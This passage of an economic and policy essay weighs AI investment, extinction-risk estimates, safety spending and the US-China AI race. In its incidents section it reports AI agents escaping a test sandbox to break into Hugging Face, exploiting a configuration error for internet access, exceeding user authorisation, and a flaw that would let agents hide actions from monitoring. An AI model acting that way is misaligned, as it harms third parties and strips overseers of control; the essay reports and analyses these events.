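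Other estimates lie between these extremes. Capital Economics, a research firm, puts the contribution at about 0.3 percentage points in 2025, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* (2026), while Morningstar's *US Economic Outlook* (2026) puts it at 0.4. With the economy growing by about 2% a year, AI investment would account for between a seventh and a fifth of growth. Barron's, an American financial weekly, calculated that AI-related categories produced 37% of growth in the first nine months of 2025 but only 14% in the third quarter, as 余 reported in *AI拉動效應放緩 第3季對美國GDP貢獻度創今年最低*. Those categories include software and research in general, much of which has little to do with AI. The safest figure is 0.3 or 0.4 points, since American builders and programmers do part of the work even when the chips are foreign.

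Imports of AI equipment have little net effect on measured American growth, because the same equipment also counts as investment and the two entries roughly cancel out. Analysts at the firm Eyler estimated that these imports took about 1.5 points off growth in the third quarter of 2026, according to Коммерсантъ's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США*, but growth would not have been 1.5 points higher without them.

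The risk from AI depends little on who made the chips. An imported chip adds as much computing power as one made in Arizona, even though it adds nothing to American GDP when it arrives. When Amazon fills a data centre in Virginia with South Korean memory chips, part of the growth happens in South Korea, but the computing power is in the United States, and decisions about how to use it are made there. National growth figures therefore understate how much the boom increases American AI capability.

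Spending figures overstate the real growth in AI investment because some of the extra money buys the same chips at a higher price. Prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, after falling for decades before the boom, according to The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*.

The boom has also drawn resources away from other industries. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that, by the first official estimate, investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% that quarter while housing investment fell. The National Memo describes businesses that could not find construction workers, and calculates that workers' real pay and benefits rose by only 0.9% over the past year. Richer households gained much more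 from their shares. In theory, people demand more safety as their incomes rise, but so far AI has grown far faster than most Americans' incomes.

### From computing power to incidents

Developers use new chips mainly to train models and to run them after training, which is called inference. More computing power for training lets them build larger models or give a model more practice. Much of this practice is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. With more chips for inference, developers can run more copies of a model at once and let each copy work for longer. Many of these copies now work as agents, which carry out long tasks by writing code and using other software.

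An agent that is good at finding software flaws can help repair or exploit them. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's rules on dangerous capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently looking for information that would help with the test. *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* (Профиль, 2026) describes how they reached a limited set of data and several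 accounts. In September, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

OpenAI then reviewed its agents' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw affecting the protections it relies on, but they had not verified the repairs.

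These incidents were far less serious than a global catastrophe. The July test encouraged hacking, so it is weak evidence about how agents behave in ordinary use. But it shows that a model can do harm outside the company before anybody releases it, so caution about releases is not enough. Money was only part of the cause. Computing power helped make the agents capable, but the September incident also depended on a configuration error that a poorer company could have made.

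### Pauses and promises

OpenAI responded in August by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and keeping its largest planned training run on hold. It reported in *Path to Astra* that it restarted that run on 28 August. Help Net Security reports that the stricter security caused significant costs and delays. The new monitoring alone adds an estimated 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers.

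After the September incident, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, this time for 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within what users authorised, Reuters (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

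Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and OpenAI promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported.

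OpenAI was able to give up weeks of training and still raise money, which a struggling company might not have managed. But both pauses followed an incident, so fear of another one explains them at least as well as wealth does. Comparing how richer and poorer developers responded to the same danger would better show whether wealth lets companies be careful.

The two pauses also lasted only 25 days in total, and the data centres kept growing during them. A developer that stops training for a month may have more chips when it resumes, and can then make up some of the lost time. If training paused for a long time while construction continued, the next advance could be more abrupt.

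### Pressure to keep going

The largest companies believe that investing too little in AI is more dangerous than investing too much, according to 劉. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to its rivals, and the world gains little safety if the rivals are less careful. This is why Amodei asked for coordination. The White House accord doesn't solve the problem, because a company that breaks a voluntary promise faces no legal penalty.

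The Spokesman-Review reports that Trump and his advisers took the high estimates of AI's share of growth as proof of an economic renaissance that regulation must not impede. On the day of the accord, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. The dispute over imported equipment therefore matters politically. If AI produced 92% of American growth, slowing it would greatly reduce growth. But Capital Economics estimates that a 10% annual fall in AI spending would take only about 0.1% off GDP growth. The indirect effect could be larger, because richer Americans have been spending more as their AI shares rose and might cut back if the shares fell.

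Voters and investors may slow the boom. CBS News reports that after the Democrats' large gains in the November 2026 midterm elections, economists and investors expected data centres to become slower and more expensive to build. Capital Economics also doubts that AI companies can earn the roughly $2 trillion in revenue they would need by the early 2030s to justify continued spending at this level. Such a slowdown would give safety researchers more time, but it could also lead companies to cut spending on monitoring.

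### Whether bringing AI forward reduces other risks

If very capable AI could help with other risks, as Bostrom thought, delaying it would leave the world facing those risks for longer. Beckstead, whose thesis compared the value of saving lives in rich and poor countries, tried to weigh the harm from this delay against the risk from AI in a 2015 post on GiveWell's blog, *Differential technological development*. His estimates are now out of date, but his method is easy to repeat.

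Beckstead used a survey from a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk at Oxford University. The median participant gave a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, with five percentage points coming from AI. That leaves 14 points for everything else. Beckstead spread these evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, and assumed that safe advanced AI would make the other risks negligible. Bringing AI forward by five years then removes

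5 × 14 / 85 ≈ 0.82 points

of other risk. The gain disappears if the hurry raises the risk from AI by 0.82 points, from 5% to 5.82%. This is an increase of about 16.5% in proportion to the original risk.

Beckstead didn't estimate how much speeding up AI would raise the risk from it, but he gave an example in which 20 more years of safety research would halve that risk, from 5% to 2.5%. Getting AI a year sooner would then add an average of 0.125 percentage points to the risk from AI and remove about 0.165 points of other risk, so in this example speeding up AI makes extinction less likely.

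If AI arrives s years earlier, N years remain until 2100, and AI risk is R times all other risk, an increase in AI risk of s / (N × R) cancels the gain. If AI risk is ten times all other risk, an increase of only 0.6% cancels a five-year gain.

Newer estimates give AI a larger share of the total. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reports that in March 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with about three percentage points from AI. It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of about 16.7%, with ten points from AI. Neither estimate comes from an expert survey. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential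 Risk?* (Jones, 2025). Those medians cover only AI, so the last row of the table combines the lower one with the Metaculus figure for other causes. The three newer rows assume that 74 years remain until 2100.

| Estimates used | Risk from AI | Risk from other causes | Rise in AI risk that cancels a five-year gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | 5% | 14% | 16.5% |
| Metaculus, 2026 | 3% | 2% | 4.5% |
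| Ord, 2020 | 10% | 6.7% | 4.5% |
| AI researchers, with Metaculus for other causes | 5% | 2% | 2.7% |

With these numbers, Beckstead's example gives the opposite result. If 20 years of research would still halve the risk from AI, each year of research lost adds 0.075 percentage points of AI risk on the Metaculus figures but removes only 0.027 points of other risk. On that assumption, speeding up AI is safer only if AI risk is less than about half of all other risk. AI risk was about a third of other risk in the 2008 estimates, but is at least one and a half times as large as other risk in the newer ones.

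The calculation also applies to OpenAI's pauses. If they delayed safe advanced AI by 25 days, they were worthwhile as long as they cut the risk from AI by at least 0.06% in relative terms. The real threshold is probably lower, because other developers kept working, so the overall delay was shorter.

An extra billion dollars of AI investment equals about 12 hours of the four companies' spending. If it brought advanced AI forward by 12 hours, the Metaculus figures and Beckstead's example together imply that the chance of extinction would rise by a net one in 1.5 million or so. The actual speed-up would probably be smaller, since developers also need new ideas, electricity and skilled people.

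All these results share the weaknesses of Beckstead's model, many of which he listed himself. Other risks are unlikely to be spread evenly over the century. If a dangerous technology would arrive only after advanced AI, bringing AI forward by a few years does not reduce the risk from that technology. AI might greatly reduce the danger from biological weapons but not from nuclear ones. In a comment on the post, Brian Tomasik added that more powerful but narrow AI, which arrives earlier, might help small groups do more damage. He put AI risk at close to ten times all other risk.

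Beckstead had little confidence in the conference estimates, and guessed that the survey had attracted unusually worried people. The respondents' 5% estimate for AI also presumably included assumptions about when AI would arrive and how well prepared the world would be. His model covers only extinction and leaves out who develops AI first. He suspected that developers would take more care in a stable and peaceful world, which would make the location of progress important as well as its speed.

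The value of a year of preparation also depends on how many years are left. Growiec and Prettner report that Metaculus users expected transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, around 2032. If that forecast is right, bringing transformative AI forward by five years would remove almost all the time left to prepare, whereas most of that time would remain if it were due in 2060.

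### How much risk faster growth could justify

Beckstead counted only lives at risk, but the companies building data centres also promise great wealth. Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for it. They divide the route to catastrophe into four steps. Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁. It takes over the important decisions with probability p₂, because people hand them over or because it seizes them. With probability p₃, its goals then conflict with human welfare from the start. If they don't, there is still a probability p₄ that something goes wrong later and the system resists correction. The chance of catastrophe is

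p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If every step has a 50% chance, the total risk is about 19%. The risk is almost the same, about 20%, if transformative AI is certain to arrive but a takeover is less likely, with p₂ and p₃ at 30% and p₄ at 50%. These probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has surveyed experts on the separate steps. The computing power added in the American boom mainly makes transformative AI more likely or brings it sooner, while safety research can reduce the other three probabilities.

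Growiec and Prettner then imagine a planner who chooses between two futures. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year and AI poses no risk of extinction. With a takeover, either everybody dies at once or consumption grows by 30% a year forever. The planner discounts the future at 3% a year.

The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With the rate that Trammell and Aschenbrenner also used (γ = 1.5), the planner accepts at most a 0.28% chance of extinction. (Growiec and Prettner's table gives a probability of 0.0028, but their text gives 0.0028%.) If extra consumption loses its value more slowly (γ = 1), the planner accepts a 45% chance. The results differ so much because the benefits of wealth have an upper limit when γ is above 1.

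Most of the studies that Growiec and Prettner cite put γ above 1, but they measure how individuals treat their own money and safety. It is unclear whether the same value should be used for a risk to everybody. Decisions about AI may also fall to a few politicians and company heads who are unusually willing to take risks, or who feel that competition leaves them no choice. Growiec and Prettner note that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk have mentioned in interviews a chance of catastrophe of about 10% to 25%, yet their companies continue to develop AI.

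### How much to spend on safety

Jones assumes that AI will arrive regardless, and asks what share of national output people should spend on making it safer. He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by cutting back economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous.

American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person. But spending may remove only part of the risk, so Jones multiplies three quantities:

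s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here s is the share of output that goes to safety, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. η measures how well spending works. If η is 0.01, 1% more spending cuts the risk by 0.01% of its value. With that η, a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 0.018, and people should spend about 1.8% of output on safety.

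The full model replaces this rough calculation with the assumptions below. Jones also ran it ten million times, drawing each value at random from the range shown.

| Assumption | Main case | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI kills everyone if nobody pays for safety | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of this risk that money could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's entire GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
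| Value of preventing one death | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

In the main case, people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best amount averages 8.1% of GDP across all runs. It is at least 1% in 65.1% of runs and zero in 33.1%, where the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. These figures exclude people not yet born. Including a future population as large as today's raises the best amount in the main case to 29.5%.

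The estimates of effectiveness are the weakest part, because nobody knows whether spending a year's entire GDP would remove half of the removable risk or a tenth. There may not be enough trained researchers to use so much money well, at least at first. Jones also treats the danger as a single event at the end of the period. Growiec and Prettner include the possibility that AI seems safe for years and then becomes dangerous, and spending before AI arrives might not prevent that. But Jones's main case assumes a much lower risk than the AI researchers in Grace's survey do. When he lets the risk range up to 10%, the average recommended spending rises to 20.7% of GDP.

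American GDP is about $31 trillion, so 1% would be $310 billion a year. Jones's average of 8.1% would be about $2.5 trillion, more than three times what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest in 2026. Actual safety spending is far smaller, though estimates of it are poor. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post written with the help of AI, claims that spending is more than a thousand times too low, which would put it below about $1.5 billion even by the post's highest target. This estimate is too weak to rely on, and it predates OpenAI's new monitoring. But even $10 billion a year would be about 0.03% of GDP.

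Safety spending includes income lost to caution as well as research budgets. Most of what Americans gave up during the pandemic was lost business, and by the same standard, the income OpenAI loses by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra also counts.

As with pandemic defence, companies have too little reason to spend this much themselves. Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research. If three quarters of the four companies' investment goes on computing equipment, a 10% tax would raise about $55 billion a year. This is less than 0.2% of American GDP, but it would pay for far more safety research than companies and charities appear to fund today.

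## Catch-up growth in China and competition in AI

China is the strongest challenge to the claim that growth in poor countries doesn't affect AI risk. Its output per person at market exchange rates rose from about $320 in 1990, slightly less than India's, to about $13,300 in 2024. Adjusted for inflation, it rose roughly fourteenfold, or 8% a year. China spent less than 0.6% of its output on R&D in 1996 and about 2.7% in 2024, by which time its research budget rivalled that of the United States.

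In January 2025, a little-known Chinese company called DeepSeek released a model that seemed to rival the best American ones, according to *China’s AI runs on American chips* by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. China had gone from deep poverty to near the frontier of AI in about 35 years. Halstead could treat China as an exception because much of this growth had already happened. It is less clear that anyone could have done so in 1990.

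### What an observer in 1990 could have known

By the end of the 1980s, there was already some evidence that China could catch up. Its economy had grown by about 9% a year during the decade. More than three quarters of its adults could read, compared with about half in India. It had built nuclear weapons and launched a satellite when it was even poorer. In 1986, the government had started the 863 Programme, which funded research in fields including biotechnology, computing and automation.

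Other evidence suggested that China would not catch up. Annual growth had fallen to about 4% after the government crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989, and many of the country's best students were leaving for American universities. Very few poor countries had sustained rapid growth for decades. An observer asked to name America's future rival in AI would probably have said Japan, which was spending heavily on its Fifth Generation computer project. A careful forecaster might have given China a small but real chance of reaching the frontier.

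Even a small chance would have mattered more than the direct effect on research. China's output in 1990 was about $360 billion, so an extra billion dollars a year would have raised it by 0.28%. If China had kept that advantage and otherwise grown as it did, it would have reached each later level of output about 12 days sooner. A forecaster who gave China a one-in-twenty chance of reaching the frontier should have counted this as an expected 14 hours. By comparison, moving a billion dollars from the United States to a country like Ethiopia delays the world's research by about six minutes. (Twelve days of Chinese progress is worth less than 12 days of world progress, and the calculation doesn't show whether an earlier Chinese arrival makes AI safer.)

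The same reasoning applies much less to Malawi, because Malawi is small. If its roughly 22 million people became as rich as the Chinese are now and spent the same share of output on research, they would spend about $8 billion a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together may invest more than 90 times as much in 2026. Also, if the most dangerous period for AI comes within the next 20 years, a country that needs 35 years to catch up will do so too late to affect it.

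### How far behind Chinese models are

Analysts usually measure China's position in AI by how long ago the best American models performed as well as the best Chinese ones do now. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anybody can download, were four months behind closed ones. This estimate compares types of model rather than countries, but the highest-scoring open model in its data, Kimi K2.6, came from the Chinese company Moonshot.

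Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability score. For each day from January to late May, it took the best open model and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, an open model can pass this test even if its estimated score is lower than the closed model's. If its estimated score had to be strictly higher, the gap would be six months.

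The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured only the ability to attack computer systems. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it put two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models released four months earlier. On a longer test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it was nearly seven months behind. AISI considers this second result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. The longer test also doesn't show whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The simulated networks had no active defenders, unlike well-defended real ones.

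Other tests show larger gaps. In April, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, although DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks implied a gap of about two months. CAISI included tests that developers could not have seen. The forum post *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, objects that both CAISI and Epoch AI run models in simple setups, without the coding tools that developers train them to use.

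Later results do not show that China has caught up. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's new model completed an average of 17 steps of the same simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. These figures come from different tests, so they do not prove that the gap widened during the year.

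*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reported a much smaller performance gap of about 3%. Percentages can be misleading here, because a gap of a few per cent can represent many months of progress. On Epoch AI's scale, Kimi K2.6 scored about 5% less than the leading American model of April 2026, but GPT-4, then three years old, scored only 21% less.

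A gap of several months gives defenders some time to repair software before an attacker can download a similarly capable model. But Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Once a company releases a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them or monitor who uses them.

### A model of the race

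A country that catches up adds competitors as well as capability. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition might affect safety. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, and either succeeds, with probability s, or causes a disaster.

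A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, the other teams get 1 − e, where e is their enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

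Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 both choose a safety level of 0.5, and neither knows either team's capability. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.5 more than losing, so the team gains 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now 0.01 more likely to end in disaster, so it also loses 0.005. The team therefore has no reason to change its safety level, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

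Now add a third team. Each team would have won only a third of the time, so it has less to lose from taking a risk. The teams keep cutting safety until it reaches one third, and the risk of disaster rises to 67%. In general, when teams know nothing about capability,

s = µ / (e n),

up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the risk of disaster at two levels of enmity, with µ = 1 throughout.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Three teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Three teams, e = 0.5 |
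|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Only its own | 67% | 75% | 56% | 63% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 75% | 42% | 53% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak has a strong reason to gamble on safety, and a leader that sees a close rival skimps on safety to stay ahead. Adding a team usually increases the risk too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than skimping on safety. In that case, with µ = 4 and e = 0.5, a third team reduces the risk from 4.7% to 3.1% because it becomes less likely that every team is weak enough to gamble.

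In these examples, enmity affects safety more than a third team does. In every row, three teams with an enmity of 0.5 are safer than two with an enmity of 1. If growth brings China into the race but also makes the two countries less hostile to each other, the race could be safer than one between two bitter enemies.

### How real states differ from the model

In the model, each team's capability is fixed before the race, but Chinese developers' capability depends partly on American progress. They can train AI models on the outputs of better ones, a method called distillation, and copy techniques that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers could not do this.

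If that is right, an American slowdown would also slow China to some degree. If American companies tested new models for six extra months before releasing them, Chinese developers would have six fewer months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that this would probably preserve the real gap, while limits on American computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. The estimate depends on how much Chinese developers learn from American ones, which outsiders can only infer.

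It is also unclear who counts as a team. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of Chinese ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 programmes in 37 countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of the programmes had no realistic chance of winning. Counting programmes understates the importance of China's growth, which produced several developers close enough to the leaders to influence what they do. A government can also impose the same safety rules on all its companies, which no team in the model can do.

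Real competition doesn't have to end with one winner. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams choose between safe and unsafe work in each of many rounds, and share the market according to their speed. Customers may discover that a team has been unsafe and stop buying from it. As an invented example that ignores accidents, suppose the market is worth 100 a round, safety costs 5, and an unsafe team works twice as fast. Two safe teams each earn 45. A team that switches to unsafe work earns 67 if nobody finds out, but a one-in-three chance of exposure lowers its expected earnings to about 44. The risk of exposure would do less to deter a secret military programme, because it has no customers to lose.

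*To regulate or not* (2019) models accidents that hurt only the developer that skipped precautions. This is a reasonable assumption for a product that fails in front of customers, but not for an AI system that escapes its developer's control, the case Armstrong and colleagues had in mind.

A more basic objection is that racing may not serve the states that race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that advocates of racing overstate the prize and overlook how one country's racing provokes the other's. These advocates treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. But if the United States could make its rival slower and less frightened by holding back, racing is not clearly the better choice.

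### American controls on chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. The official aim was to limit military uses, including weapons design. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said a few weeks earlier that America should keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. The policy has changed over time. In December 2025, for example, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China its H200 chip if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

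The controls are an unusual attempt to slow one advanced sector of China's economy while the rest grows. China's official growth rate stayed at about 5% a year from 2023 to 2025, so if the controls slowed that sector, they did not do so by making China poor.

There is reasonable evidence that export controls on chips have reduced China's computing power. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Part of this difference would exist without the controls, because China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on chips, not a lack of money. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that export controls, chip technology that is still maturing and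 a crackdown on distillation could put Chinese models up to nine months behind.

Chinese companies have found several substitutes. They bought weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules, rented computing power abroad, and in some cases used smuggled chips. DeepSeek became very good at getting more out of each chip. The government put about $47 billion into a new semiconductor fund in 2024, and Huawei now makes AI chips in China. These substitutes are not yet full replacements. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Huawei chips and had gone back to Nvidia's for training.

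The controls therefore seem to have made Chinese AI more expensive and delayed it somewhat, without removing China from the competition. It is hard to say how many months the delay was, because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. They also gave China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, which could make later controls less effective.

The race model shows how controls might affect safety as well as speed. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6. If controls widen the lead to 0.5 and change nothing else, safety rises to 1. If they also raise enmity to 1, safety is 0.5, lower than before the controls.

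Amodei relies on the helpful half of this argument in his September essay, where he wrote that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows and should therefore keep that lead as large as possible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that fear of China is greater than the measured gap justifies. A larger lead makes AI safer only if the leading country uses it to be more careful, and an American government that never feels far enough ahead will not do that.

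### Whether wealth and trade give both countries more to lose

China's growth also gave its people more to protect. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model gives a rough estimate of the effect if income stands in for consumption and each country has its own planner. American income per person is about three times China's after adjusting for local prices. With their value for how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable (γ = 1.5), and other things equal, a Chinese planner would accept a hazard rate about 1.7 times as high as an American one would. At China's 1990 income, the Chinese planner would accept a rate about 3.7 times as high as at today's income. On this account, a rival is most dangerous if it can build advanced AI while its people are still poor, and China is now well past that point.

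Trade may reduce enmity too. The United States and China traded about $580 billion of goods in 2024, and a war would destroy most of that trade. But Britain and Germany were also major trading partners before they went to war in 1914, and many people knew Norman Angell's argument that war between industrial countries had become economically futile. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade discourages war only while both sides expect it to continue. American export controls and Chinese limits on rare earths weaken that expectation, because each country is using the other's dependence against it.

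Trade and AI were on the agenda when Trump and Xi Jinping met in the United States in September 2026. The two governments agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue", according to the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

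At the summit, the United States and China also agreed on recommendations for lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). That covers roughly a tenth of their trade in 2024. The White House did not say when the incident channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to disclose.

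Experts interviewed by the American broadcaster VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested some answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report such incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that relations would allow.

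In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that work on the dialogue had begun. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The report gives no results or opening date for the dialogue.

A working channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, which matters most during a crisis, but it would not oblige either country to slow down. In the race model, better information about a rival's capability can make the race more dangerous. Information about accidents, by contrast, can help both sides avoid a disaster without revealing how close either is to winning.

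### Whether India and the Gulf states are following

India is the only country besides China with more than a billion people, so its growth could eventually have a similar effect. Its output per person was about $2,700 in 2024, roughly the same in dollars as China's in 2007. But China spent about 1.4% of its output on research in 2007, while India's latest official figure is about 0.6%. If India's output per person grew by 6% a year, it would take about 27 years to reach China's present level.

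India has more talent than these figures suggest, but much of it works elsewhere. The think tank MacroPolo found that only about a fifth of the leading AI researchers with Indian first degrees were working in India in 2022. By contrast, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number stay there to work. In 2024, the Indian government approved a programme worth about $1.25 billion to provide computing power and support Indian models. Foreign companies are investing far more. In late 2025, Google announced a $15 billion investment in an Indian AI hub over five years, and Microsoft promised to invest $17.5 billion in the country over four. These data centres will increase computing power in India, but American companies will control much of it.

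The Gulf states are taking a different route, because they already have capital and cheap energy but few researchers. In 2023, a government institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon-40B, an early Emirati model that scored 103.5 on Epoch AI's index, well below GPT-4's 126. The United Arab Emirates has since focused more on data centres and on shares in American AI companies. In May 2025, it announced plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, including a one-gigawatt project with OpenAI and other foreign partners. Saudi Arabia founded a state-backed AI company, Humain, in the same month.

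Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates still need American permission to buy the best chips. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed Saudi Arabia's Humain and the UAE's G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Washington therefore has more influence over a new data centre in Abu Dhabi than over one in Shanghai. That influence would shrink if Chinese chips became good enough for the Gulf states to buy instead.

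## Biological laboratories and biosafety as more countries grow richer

A laboratory for the world's most dangerous viruses is easier for a country to acquire than the chips needed to train an advanced AI model, which few companies make and the US government can stop it from buying. The drug company GSK opened Spain's first such laboratory near Madrid in March 2026, after converting existing rooms for €5.2 million, according to El País' *Dentro del primer laboratorio en España de alta bioseguridad* (2026). A billion dollars would pay for more than 150 such conversions, although GSK already had a suitable building and experienced staff.

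Halstead expected advanced biological research to stay in rich countries. If he is right, growth in India or the Philippines adds little to the danger of an engineered pandemic. But if biological risk spreads with income, every country that can afford good universities and laboratories adds to the danger. Such countries can also detect outbreaks sooner and treat more of the sick.

### Where the laboratories are

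There are four biosafety levels (BSL) for laboratories. BSL-3 laboratories handle serious pathogens such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. BSL-4 laboratories handle deadly pathogens that cause infections that are especially hard to prevent or treat, and most of their staff work in sealed suits with their own air supply.

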